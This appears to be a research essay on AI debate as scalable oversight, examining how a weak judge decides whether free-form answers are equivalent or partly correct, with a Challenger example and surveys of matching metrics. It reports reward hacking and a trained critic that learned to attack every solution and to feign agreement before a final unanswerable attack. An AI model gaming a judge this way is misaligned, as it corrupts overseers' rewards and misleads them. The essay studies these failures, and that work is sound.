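# Judging Answer Equivalence and Partial Correctness of Free-Form Claims in AI Oversight

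## What changes when AI debaters write their own answers

AI debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions their supervisors cannot answer alone. Two systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the system that convinces the judge earns a reward. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, a family of methods that aim to keep supervision accurate as AI systems grow more capable.

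Most debate experiments have given the debaters two prewritten answers, one right and one wrong. Few questions outside the laboratory come with such a pair. When debaters write free-form answers instead, the judge faces two problems that prewritten answers avoid. The first is answer equivalence, or whether two differently worded answers settle the question in the same way. The second is partial correctness, where an answer is right in some respects and wrong or incomplete in others.

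### Why a weaker judge supervises a stronger system

Supervising an AI system is easy when a person can demonstrate the task, and manageable when they can only recognise a good result. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, give the example of a robot doing a backflip. A person may have no idea how to control the robot's joints but can see whether the backflip worked. Supervision becomes difficult when an answer's flaws are too subtle for the person to notice. A second AI system could point them out, but its objections may also have flaws that need pointing out. In a debate, two systems continue this exchange until the judge knows enough to decide.

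A program can sometimes judge an answer by running code against tests or comparing a number with a stored solution. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, contrast such tasks with creative writing and the design of scientific experiments, where developers depend on expensive expert labels or on ratings from another AI model. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post from Google DeepMind, note that a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), which is too much for any person to mark quickly. They expect developers to let today's models supply the reward for training the next generation, so the judge would routinely be weaker than the system it judges.

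Because training turns the verdict into reward, a system can profit from the judge's mistakes. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises the judge's score without improving what the score should measure. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind the post, saw it happen on mathematics problems when the judge had no critic to help it. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, that is, training on an AI judge's scores.)

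### The debate game

The game that Irving and colleagues proposed has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers "may be the same".
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

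The judge also needs a rule for choosing the winner. One suggested rule is "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. A debater who abandons Alaska halfway and proposes Hawaii should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. The judge hears only the line of argument that two strong opponents chose to contest, not every argument about every destination.

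Debate depends on a claim about people and machines that only experiments can settle, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues support it with an analogy from the theory of computation, in which the judge is a fast program *H* that reads a statement and outputs true or false. Alone, *H* can answer only questions that are easy to compute, the class P. If one system may supply a piece of evidence *x*, the judge can answer any question *q* for which some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) true, which is the class NP. If an opponent may then reply with *y*, some *x* must make *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) true for every *y*. When the number of turns grows polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play reaches PSPACE, the class of all questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But because this judge only labels a single statement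 true or false, it cannot rate a statement as mostly true and never has to compare two wordings.

In the first experiment, two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and revealed it to the judge one pixel at a time, each claiming a different digit. A judge shown six random pixels named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In debates with six pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of the time if the lying program had to declare its false digit beforehand, and 74.4% if it could adapt its lie during the debate. Much of the benefit therefore came from fixing the false claim in advance, which is simple with digits because they can't be paraphrased.

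Irving and colleagues write that debaters may choose what to argue for, "including both arguing for the same thing". They did not intend the finished game to assign a debater to lie. Agreement is therefore an ordinary outcome in their design, and training that rewards true answers ought to make it more common.

### Training, use and the formats of debate

A debate can help someone decide about an answer at the time of use. It can also produce a reward in training, which changes how the system answers later questions. Irving and colleagues had training in mind, and once training is over, their system can stop after step 2 and give its answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton likewise keep only the first response at deployment. A judge who misreads an answer at the time of use gets one question wrong, but if the same misreading is repeated through training, the system learns which wordings are rewarded.

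Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer without an opponent. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. They meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns only to sound truthful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) finds the same structure in everyday use, where a person must decide whether to accept one model's answer.

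Debate comes in two main formats. In two-answer debate, each debater gives an answer and the judge compares them, as in the vacation example. In proposer–critic debate, one side answers, the other criticises, and the judge rules on that answer. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree or disagree with the proposer. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training runs, the critic received whatever share of the reward the judge withheld from the proposer, so it always gained from a rejection.

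When debaters give two answers, the judge has to decide whether the answers mean the same thing. Proposer–critic debate mostly spares the judge this question because there is only one answer. But anyone checking the judge's verdict against a known correct answer still has to decide whether the proposer's answer matches it, since the two will rarely use the same words.

### What fixed options supplied

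Most debate experiments in 2023 and 2024 avoided these difficulties by supplying the answers and assigning the sides. Michael and colleagues recruited people, many of them from a university debate team, to argue about short science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset with four options per question. The researchers kept the correct option and the wrong one that annotators had most often marked as the best distractor. Judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy.

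Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used language models as debaters. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48%, respectively, for judges who heard no arguments. They, too, paired each question's correct answer with its best distractor, and used only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous.

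Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, widened the range to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, and turned each into a choice between two options. Debate beat consultancy on all nine when the researchers assigned the sides. They also tried "open" versions, in which the consultant or one of the debaters argued for the option it preferred. In open debate, the other debater had to argue for the remaining option. The researchers left letting both debaters defend the same answer to future work.

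Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) also assigned debaters their answers in advance in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a model on debates against copies of itself, using the judge's confidence in its side as the reward, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. In one sample debate, about why a family in a story is travelling together, one debater must argue that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and the other that they hope to make money.

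The people who built the dataset wrote the two answers in that debate to differ, so nobody needs to check whether they do. A real family could have both motives, but the dataset marks exactly one answer as correct, which rules out a finding that both are partly right. The verdict can therefore be a pick, or a degree of confidence in that pick.

The scoring rule of Michael and colleagues makes sense only if the two answers exclude each other and one of them is true. Their judge divides 100% between the two options, and each debater scores the base-2 logarithm of the probability on their own side. If the judge puts 70% on the missionaries and 30% on the money, the debaters score about −0.51 and −1.74, where closer to zero is better. If the debaters had written their own answers, one might have written "to found a colony" and the other "to settle a new world". A judge convinced by both might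 want to put 90% on each, but the probabilities must add up to 100%. A judge who thought both were wrong could not record that opinion either.

By 2026, some researchers had stopped using preset answer options. Elasky and colleagues had proposers write computer programs and solve visual puzzles, and Kenton and colleagues trained a model that wrote its own solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. Both groups chose tasks that software could grade, using test cases for the programs, an exact match for the puzzle grids, and a final answer in a set format for the mathematics. This is a sensible way to measure whether a judge is being fooled, but it also means that the debaters' freedom of wording caused little trouble in scoring. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about judges who must compare answers in ordinary prose.

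The older format persists. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still defines debate as experts arguing for "fixed, opposing positions", and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) lists letting debaters choose their positions as one variation on debate.

### Four answers about Challenger

Suppose a judge has no preset options to choose from, and debaters have written four answers to the question "What caused the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986?"

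- **A.** An O-ring seal in the right booster failed in the cold.
- **B.** Cold stiffened a rubber gasket in a joint of the right-hand booster and hot gas burned through.
- **C.** A seal in the left booster failed in the cold.
- **D.** Something went wrong with the propulsion system, possibly a seal.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to the aft field joint of the right solid rocket motor, a joint between two segments of the booster. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas inside. The gap they sealed widened as the motor ignited, and the rings had to spring back into shape fast enough to fill it. The air temperature at launch was 36 degrees Fahrenheit, 15 degrees below the next coldest launch, and the Commission estimated that the coldest point of the joint was about 28 degrees. In its tests, a compressed O-ring at 75 degrees was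 five times as responsive as one at 30. Gas leaked through the joint, a flame was visible about 58 seconds into the flight, and the leak weakened or pierced the external fuel tank, which began the break-up. The Commission cleared the left booster and the shuttle's main engines. It blamed a "faulty design" that was too sensitive to several factors, including temperature.

A is correct according to this record, though brief. B explains more of the same failure in almost entirely different words. C is worded almost like A but names a booster that the Commission ruled out. D is harder to judge because it is true if "propulsion system" includes the boosters, but misleading to a reader who takes the term to mean the main engines. Its "possibly" is a hedge, wording that weakens a claim or makes it correct in more cases. None of the four mentions the faulty design, which was part of the Commission's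 conclusion, so even A and B are incomplete.

A judge of free-form answers has three decisions to make here, and with fixed options the researchers had made the first two in advance.

A judge who decides whether answers agree by looking for shared words will pair A with C and separate A from B. Both decisions are wrong if the goal is to identify what failed. Whether D agrees with A depends on how much detail the question requires.

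Answer C is right about the seal and the cold but wrong about the booster. Answer D contains nothing plainly false but gives the reader very little information. To rank them by correctness, a judge must decide how heavily to penalize a wrong detail compared with a missing one.

The debaters' reward depends on whether the judge picks a winner, declares a tie, or gives a graded verdict, which is a score or probability. If a zero-sum debate pits A against B and the judge has to name a winner, one debater loses even though its answer is as good as its opponent's.

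## Deciding whether two answers say the same thing

Shared words are a poor guide to whether the Challenger answers agree, but "same meaning" is too strict a standard. B mentions stiffened rubber and escaping gas and A mentions neither, so an engineer writing a report could not swap one for the other. Both still give the same answer to someone who only wants to know what failed, and a judge of answer equivalence needs to test for this looser kind of agreement.

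### Questions as divisions of possibilities

The study of meaning in logic and linguistics offers an exact sense for the phrase "settle in the same way". In 1958 the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed that an answer is a statement, even if the speaker says only a word or two of it; that the possible answers to a question exclude one another and together cover every possibility; and that knowing what a question means is knowing what counts as an answer to it. *Questions*, a handbook chapter by Groenendijk and Stokhof, explains that if all three principles hold, a question divides the possible situations into non-overlapping cells, one for each complete answer. "Is it raining?" makes two cells, and "Which of Ann and Bob came?" makes four: neither came, only Ann came, only Bob came, or both came.

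Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984) had earlier used this picture to explain answers in *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*. An answer rules out situations. A complete answer rules out every cell but one, while a partial answer rules out some cells but leaves several. The questioner's knowledge also matters because it has already ruled out some situations.

Their apparatus yields a definition. Let *Q* be the set of cells, *J* the situations that fit the background information, and *P* the situations in which an answer is true. The cells that the answer leaves open are

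open(*P*) = { *X* in *Q* : *X*, *J* and *P* have at least one situation in common }

Two answers *P*₁ and *P*₂ are equivalent relative to the question when open(*P*₁) = open(*P*₂).

Suppose the question about Challenger separates situations by which part failed and why. In the first cell, a seal in the right booster failed because of the cold. In the second, a seal in the left booster failed because of the cold. In the third, a seal in the right booster failed because of a manufacturing defect. In the fourth, a main engine failed, and so on. Answer A leaves only the first cell open. So does B, because the stiffening and the escaping gas are details within that cell. C leaves only the second cell open. D leaves open every cell in which some part of the propulsion system failed, so it is not equivalent to any of the others.

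Whether A and B match depends on the reader's background information. B never uses the words "O-ring" or "seal", but a reader who knows that rubber O-rings closed the booster's joints can see that "rubber gasket" refers to the same part. Someone who thinks gaskets and O-rings are separate components will conclude that A and B blame different things. Groenendijk and Stokhof similarly point out that a reply naming a person and a reply describing them can be logically independent, yet serve equally well for someone who knows whom the description fits. This is a problem for oversight because the judge usually knows less than the debaters, so two answers can be equivalent given everything the debaters know and still look different to the judge.

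### When a detail matters

The same pair of answers can agree on one question and disagree on another.

| Question | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Did a booster seal fail in the cold? | equivalent | equivalent |
| In which booster did the seal fail? | equivalent | different |
| What did the cold do to the seal? | different | equivalent |

According to B in the last row, the cold stiffened the rubber. A and C are equivalent only in that neither specifies whether the rubber stiffened, cracked or shrank.

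One question is finer than another when each of its cells fits inside a single cell of the other. Two answers that leave the same cells open under the finer question also do so under the coarser one, but the reverse does not always hold. A judge who is unsure how much detail a question requires can therefore choose the finer division to avoid treating different answers as the same, but will then separate answers that a sensible questioner would have treated as the same.

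People who ask questions in English rarely specify which answers count as the same, and researchers who group answers by meaning constantly face this problem. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical question answering, describes the grouping of open-ended answers as "inherently underdetermined" because several groupings are defensible at different levels of abstraction. Its instructions tell the model to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class, and to separate answers that recommend different drugs or drug classes. If two answers recommend different drugs from the same class, the model is therefore told both to group them and to separate them.

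A second weakness of Hamblin's picture, which *Questions* acknowledges, is that it implies every question has exactly one true and complete answer in a given situation. Someone who asks "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?" will be content with either the station kiosk or the bookshop, and these answers are neither equivalent nor in conflict. *Question meaning = resolution conditions* describes, alongside the partition theory, an older family of theories in which a question's meaning is a set of basic answers. These answers need not exclude one another, so the set can include both the kiosk and the bookshop. A judge who finds that two debaters' answers differ therefore still has to check whether they conflict.

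### One direction or two

The most careful attempt to have people rate answer equivalence is *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022). It compares systems' answers with reference answers known to be right, using questions about Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset. Under its definition, a system's answer can replace the reference answer if, given the question and the passage, it contains at least the same relevant information and adds nothing misleading and no excessive amount of superfluous information. The definition applies in one direction only, so the reference answer may not be able to replace the system's answer.

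Raters in the study saw the question, the passage and both answers. They first said whether the second answer was completely different from the first. If it was not, they said whether it would convey at least the same information to someone asking that question. The researchers avoided the word "equivalence" in the instructions because people interpret it differently. Raters accepted 55% of the pairs that were not exact matches. Two raters who judged the same pair agreed 92% of the time, and Krippendorff's α, which measures agreement after allowing for chance and equals 1 when it is perfect, was 0.84. People can evidently make this judgment consistently when the answers are short and they can see the passage.

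Some of their examples show why judging equivalence requires the question and the passage. "Secondary school" can stand in for "secondary school teachers" only because the question was about which teachers are retiring. "Queen Bees" is equivalent to "women" only because Nikola Tesla used the phrase as a metaphor in the passage.

The direction of comparison matters when one answer is more detailed than the other. Asked why Warsaw has so many plant species, a system replied that the city lies where several large floral regions meet, while the reference answer was just "location". The long answer is a good replacement for the short one, but using the short one instead would lose important information. This asymmetry makes sense when one answer is the reference and the other is being graded. In a two-answer debate, neither answer is the reference, so a rule that checks only one direction could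 produce different rulings depending on which debater's answer the judge read first.

Requiring that each answer can replace the other removes that problem and brings the rule close to the definition by cells, but the two still differ in some cases. When the question was which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency in humans, Bulian and colleagues' raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" in place of "HIV/AIDS". They had to decide whether the longer answer was at least as good, and it is arguably better. A debate judge instead has to decide whether the two sides agree, and one side may want to dispute a second cause that the other has added.

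### Why "close enough" does not chain

The definition by cells is transitive. If answer A leaves the same cells open as answer B, and B leaves the same cells open as answer C, then A and C leave the same cells open. Practical tests usually replace "the same" with "close enough", which is not transitive.

Two answers can each match a third without matching each other, and the simplest examples are numerical. With a tolerance of 1%, 100 matches 100.9 and 100.9 matches 101.8, but 100 doesn't match 101.8, which is 1.8% higher. Rounding rules can have the same effect. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) uses a grading instruction for science-olympiad problems that accepts 6.69 when the reference is 6.7. A grader following it would presumably also accept 6.74, though neither answer is a rounding of the other.

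In prose, a vague answer can match two precise answers that disagree. For example, a lenient judge may match "A booster seal failed in the cold" with both A and C, which blame different boosters, because the vague answer only leaves out which booster it was.

Software that groups many answers often relies on transitivity to save work. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a method that takes a model's candidate answers in order of probability and compares each new one with a single representative of every existing group. The paper states that this assumes transitivity. When that assumption fails, the number of groups can depend on the order of the answers. If the vague answer about a booster seal comes first, both A and C can join its group. If A comes first, the vague answer joins A, and C starts its own group. A debate between two systems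 needs only one comparison, but concluding that the two answers agree because both match a reference relies on the same assumption.

### From matching words to matching answers

An equivalence test can make two kinds of mistake. It can treat two answers as equivalent when they differ in a way that matters to the question (a false match), or treat them as different when only their wording differs (a false mismatch). Either mistake can change which debater earns the reward. The usual tests differ a good deal in which mistake they tend to make.

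Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference, so it almost never produces a false match but very often produces false mismatches. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a model answering "the FBI" when the reference is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". Bulian and colleagues found a case in which exact match rejected "Napoleon" because the reference was "Napoleon's".

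Token F1 gives credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the candidate's words that also occur in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that also occur in the candidate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Let the reference be "O-ring failure", with "O-ring" counted as one word. The candidate "a leaking rubber seal" shares no words with it, so its F1 is 0. The candidate "no O-ring failure" has three words, and two of them occur in the reference. Precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/2, so

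F1 = 2 × (2/3) × 1 / (2/3 + 1) = (4/3) / (5/3) = 0.8

The denial scores 0.8 and the paraphrase scores 0. Full sentences have the same problem. If we count every word, including repeats, A and B have 11 and 17 words and share 4, which gives an F1 of 8/28, or 0.29. A and C have 11 and 10 words and share 8, which gives 16/21, or 0.76. A threshold of 0.5 would get both pairs wrong.

F1 also doesn't measure how close two answers are in meaning. Bulian and colleagues found a similar ratio of equivalent to non-equivalent answers across the range of scores above zero, so an answer that scores 0.6 is not twice as good as one that scores 0.3. In one of their examples, "P is not equal to NP" scores 0.84 against "NP is not equal to co-NP", even though the two are different claims about computation.

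Mathematics allows a better check, because a program can often work out whether two expressions have the same value. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compares three widely used checkers. The simplest mostly matches strings of characters, while the other two can interpret LaTeX, the notation mathematicians use to typeset formulas. All three can reject a correct answer because of how it is written. *TinyV* (2025) records correct answers that a checker rejected because of a space in "2 x", or because the model wrote ∞ where the reference had +∞. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) tried several checkers on a problem whose answer is a list of ten whole numbers. The model had given all ten, but split them into two groups of five. One rule-based checker accepted the answer and two rejected it.

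*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors, mostly in training where a checker's verdict becomes the reward. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accepted were right, but the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of the right answers. On general science questions, they accepted 35% to 58% of the right answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Results also vary with a checker's settings, and four configurations of popular checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewrites, all mathematically identical to the reference. False matches are rarer than false rejections, though one configuration accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

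These checkers don't help with the Challenger question. The traditional tool for prose is entailment. One statement entails another if the first cannot be true without the second also being true. *Propaganda AI* (2025) defines two responses as equivalent when each entails the other, and uses a language model to check both directions, with the question given as context.

A strict test of entailment in both directions separates A from B, since A can be true without any rubber stiffening. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) measured how often this happens in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. They study systems that sample several answers from a model and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. These systems must compare answers without a reference. To test the usual comparison tools, they built sets of 1,000 pairs. On pairs of correct answers that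 differed in length, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence about the capital of France, models trained to recognise entailment gave an average similarity of only 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Sentence encoders, which turn each text into a list of numbers and measure how close the lists are, make the opposite error. When the researchers changed only the key fact in correct answers, the encoder still gave the contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91. A judge using an encoder would therefore miss real disputes, rather than see false ones as it would with the first tool.

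Hoche and colleagues then trained an encoder on correct and incorrect answers to the same questions, with the question included in the input. They scored it by how well the resulting measure of disagreement picked out a model's wrong answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The encoder scored 0.759 with the question and 0.742 when retrained without it. The difference is small, but it appeared in all 18 combinations of model and dataset they tried, and the definition of equivalence gives a reason to expect it.

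### Asking a model whether an answer matches

The most flexible test is to show a language model the question, the reference answer and the new answer, and ask whether the two answers match. The instructions determine which differences count, and researchers have written very different instructions.

*FactCorrector* (2026) compares answers without the question and treats "She bought a car yesterday" as different from a reference in which the car is red. That is right if the question was about the colour, but wrong if it was whether she bought a car or a bicycle. Leaving out the question can also cause simple matching errors. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026), the reference was the letter A and option A read 49, but a judge that saw only the answers failed to match "49" to "A". This was the main type of failure in the earlier version,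 and supplying the question resolved it. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) includes the question and tells the model to ignore expressions of confidence, so that "I'm pretty sure it's X" matches "X". That suits a study of which answer a model gives, but would suit a debate judge less well if only one debater had committed to an answer. *CorpusQA* (2026) instructs the model to compare the two answers without trying to solve the problem.

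Models accept differently worded answers as equivalent much more often than rules do. *General-Reasoner* (2025) tested two other checkers on 50,000 pairs of answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had accepted as matches. A rule-based checker accepted 22.2% of the pairs, and a small trained model accepted 78.7%. Because the sample included only pairs Gemini had accepted, the comparison can reveal false mismatches but not false matches.

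*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how accurate such matching is. It compares three ways of grading a model. In multiple choice, the model picks from listed options. In answer matching, the model writes a free-form answer and a second model compares it with a reference. In judging without a reference, the second model sees only the question and the answer, and decides whether the answer is right.

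They scored each method by its agreement with the best available ground truth, using a statistic called Scott's π. Raw agreement can flatter a careless grader. If 70% of a model's answers are right, a grader that accepts everything agrees with the truth 70% of the time. Scott's π subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

π = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated from the average share of answers the two graders accept. For the careless grader, the two shares are 1 and 0.7, which average 0.85. *P*ₑ is then 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and π is (0.7 − 0.745) / 0.255, or about −0.18, compared with 1 for a perfect grader.

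The first test used hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. A 7-billion-parameter model answered them, and a rule-based checker supplied the ground truth.

| Grading method | Agreement with ground truth (Scott's π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) as matcher | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 as judge without a reference | 0.72 |
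| Multiple choice | 0.26 |

A tiny model given the reference answer judged answers far better than a model roughly 400 times its size without it. Chandak and colleagues plausibly suggest that a model without the reference more or less has to solve the problem, while a model with it only has to notice that two expressions have the same value or that one phrase paraphrases another. Multiple choice did badly mainly because it gave credit too often. In 85% of its errors, the model picked the correct option but gave a wrong answer when it had to write its own.

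The rule-based checker used as ground truth probably rejected few correct answers here, although such checkers often reject them. If it had rejected many, a good matcher would have disagreed with it, and the agreement was almost perfect. MATH answers are also mostly numbers and short formulas, which such checkers handle best.

For a harder test, on prose answers, the researchers removed the options from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two university-level multiple-choice sets, and had four leading models write free-form answers. Two of the researchers graded about 800 responses from each set by hand, using web searches and calculators. They allowed numerical answers an error of 1%. When an answer and the reference differed in detail, they accepted the answer only if it contained everything in the reference, a one-directional standard like that of Bulian and colleagues. They then kept only the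 questions that both graders considered specific enough to answer without options and that had a single correct answer. This left 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

On both sets, small Qwen3 models used as matchers agreed with a human grader nearly as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Larger DeepSeek and Llama models were within the range of human disagreement. Models that judged without a reference did worse and tended to accept wrong answers. Such acceptances made up more than 80% of the errors by DeepSeek v3 and OpenAI's o4-mini.

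The filtering limits what this result covers. It removed more than half of the questions, and the most from law, psychology and history, where people most often argue about whether two answers mean the same thing. The result is still strong evidence that models can match answers when the question fixes the level of detail and has one right answer. Chandak and colleagues also did not test what happens when a system tries to get a wrong answer past the matcher, as a debater in training would have reason to do.

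*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) supports the result with newer models. The study tested six chatbots on questions about same-day BBC reporting in six languages. The main experiment used multiple choice, but as a check, the researchers ran one day's questions with and without the options, which gave 850 paired items. Three models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro) independently compared the free-form answers with the reference answers. All three agreed on 805 items, or 94.7%. Fleiss' κ, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.915. The chatbots scored 86.9% with the options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on the grader.

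Changing the grader therefore moved the result by less than one percentage point, compared with about 16 points for removing the options. But agreement among graders is weaker evidence than agreement with the truth, because models can make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading model judges made such similar errors that their combined verdicts were worth about two independent votes. The news questions were also about names, dates, places and figures, which leave little room for dispute about whether two answers are the same.

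A matcher need not be a strong model, which is encouraging for a method that relies on weak judges. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compared a 4-billion-parameter judge with a 235-billion-parameter one and found that their judgments differed by 1.4% on average. The small model was usually stricter and tended to reject subtler rewordings. If that pattern is general, weaker judges' errors will tend to be false mismatches.

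### When there is no reference answer

All of these results depend on a reference answer, and in oversight there isn't one. A judge can still use a matcher to compare the two debaters' answers, but a match then means only that both are right or both are wrong. If the answers do not match and the question has only one right answer, at least one debater is wrong.

Suppose two debaters answer 100 questions, each with a single right answer. Both are right on 60, both give the same wrong answer on 15, exactly one is right on 20, and they give two different wrong answers on 5. A perfect matcher would report 75 agreements and 25 disagreements. Only 60 of the 75 agreements (80%) are correct, and the matcher's output doesn't show which ones. It also doesn't show which of the 25 disagreements include a right answer, or which debater gave it. Improving the matcher can't provide this information, because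 it already makes no mistakes. If both debaters are copies of one model, as they often are in training, they are likely to share more mistakes than unrelated systems would.

Hoche and colleagues confirm that their encoder groups identical false answers together as readily as identical true ones. They trained it on labels showing which answers were correct, but it learned to recognise agreement between answers instead, which suits their purpose.

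The comparison is also harder to validate without a reference, but it seems to work well on short factual questions. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which model judges grouped answers with about 94% accuracy. The most common error was separating wordy refusals with the same meaning.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested equivalence judgments on open-ended replies. It used 1,100 prompts, each with two model-written responses that people had labelled as equivalent or not. A small classifier trained on 1,000 of the pairs agreed with the human labels on 78% of the remaining 100, and an earlier classifier agreed on 79%. GPT-4o and o1-mini, which received instructions but no training on the labels, did worse than both. With only 100 test pairs, these percentages could easily be off by several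 points, and both OpenAI models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better. Some of the errors may also reflect disagreement among the labellers, who have no clear categories to go by when a prompt invites many different replies.

Longer answers are harder to compare. Two paragraphs about the Challenger disaster could agree on the seal, disagree on the booster and differ in how much weight they give the faulty design, and a yes-or-no judgment of whether they match would hide most of this. *Calibrated?*, which groups open-ended medical answers, leaves more extensive checking by human experts to future work.

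For some tasks, the judge should check whether each answer meets the requirements and ignore whether the answers match. Chandak and colleagues give the example of a request for a graph (a network of points and lines) that contains a cycle. Many graphs qualify, so two debaters could submit different ones and both be right. It is also easy to check that a graph has a cycle, and much harder to work out whether two large graphs are the same network drawn differently.

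When the answers conflict, the judge must still decide which one is right without a reference, the task on which DeepSeek v3 dropped from 0.98 to 0.72. The problem may grow as the supervised system improves. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which a model checked answers without a reference, and the share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became stronger. Neither judge heard an opponent's objections, which debate is supposed to add.

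## Debates in which both sides give the same answer in different words

The original debate game lets both debaters give the same answer. Wells and colleagues (2026) found that debaters who were free to choose their sides often presented "essentially the same solution". They then agreed with each other, if the rules allowed it, or argued about details that had no bearing on the question. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, report that they gave up two-answer debate early on because neither debater has an incentive to engage with the other if the judge rewards each only for the quality of its final answer.

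### Swapping the rival for a critic

Wells and colleagues switched to proposer–critic debate, which produces disagreement by design. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, to play both roles on the harder problems in MATH, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. In the short version, the proposer gave a solution and the critic replied. The long version added a response from the proposer and a final reply from the critic. For comparison, they trained the proposer without a critic, and also trained it with rewards based on the known correct answers, which they expected to set an upper limit on performance.

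The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the small judge, both debate versions finished between the run without a critic and the ceiling. When Qwen itself was the judge, the runs were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge could recognise almost every correct solution from the start. These results come from a single random seed, so the ranking is tentative.

The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it had found a mistake. Training rewarded it whenever the judge rejected a solution and did not penalize it for false objections. In the long version, the critic first told the judge that the proposal appeared correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the small judge became much less accurate, mainly because it was rejecting correct solutions.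 Qwen as judge also became less accurate, but more slowly. Giving the judge three possible verdicts instead of two did not prevent this, and the researchers wondered whether they had defined the three well.

The proposer kept improving as the judge got worse because the training method compares eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that earn more than the average. Suppose a badly misled judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, and half the attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.2, and on average correct attempts earn 0.1 more than that and wrong ones 0.1 less. The proposer can learn from that difference, even though the judge's verdict would be a poor guide to whether a particular answer is correct.

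Kenton and colleagues, who set a word limit for their own critic, note that Qwen could already solve most of MATH before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the gain may therefore come from Qwen learning to work within that limit, rather than learning to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

### What happens when the second debater copies the first

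A 2026 image-debate study shows what goes wrong when two debaters choose the same answer. It rebuilds the pixel experiment from "AI safety via debate". Each image has 36 cells, and the debaters reveal four of them to a judge, which estimates the probability of each of ten classes (the digits 0 to 9 in the MNIST dataset). A computer search for the best moves replaces trained debaters. The first debater always names a class before any cells are revealed.

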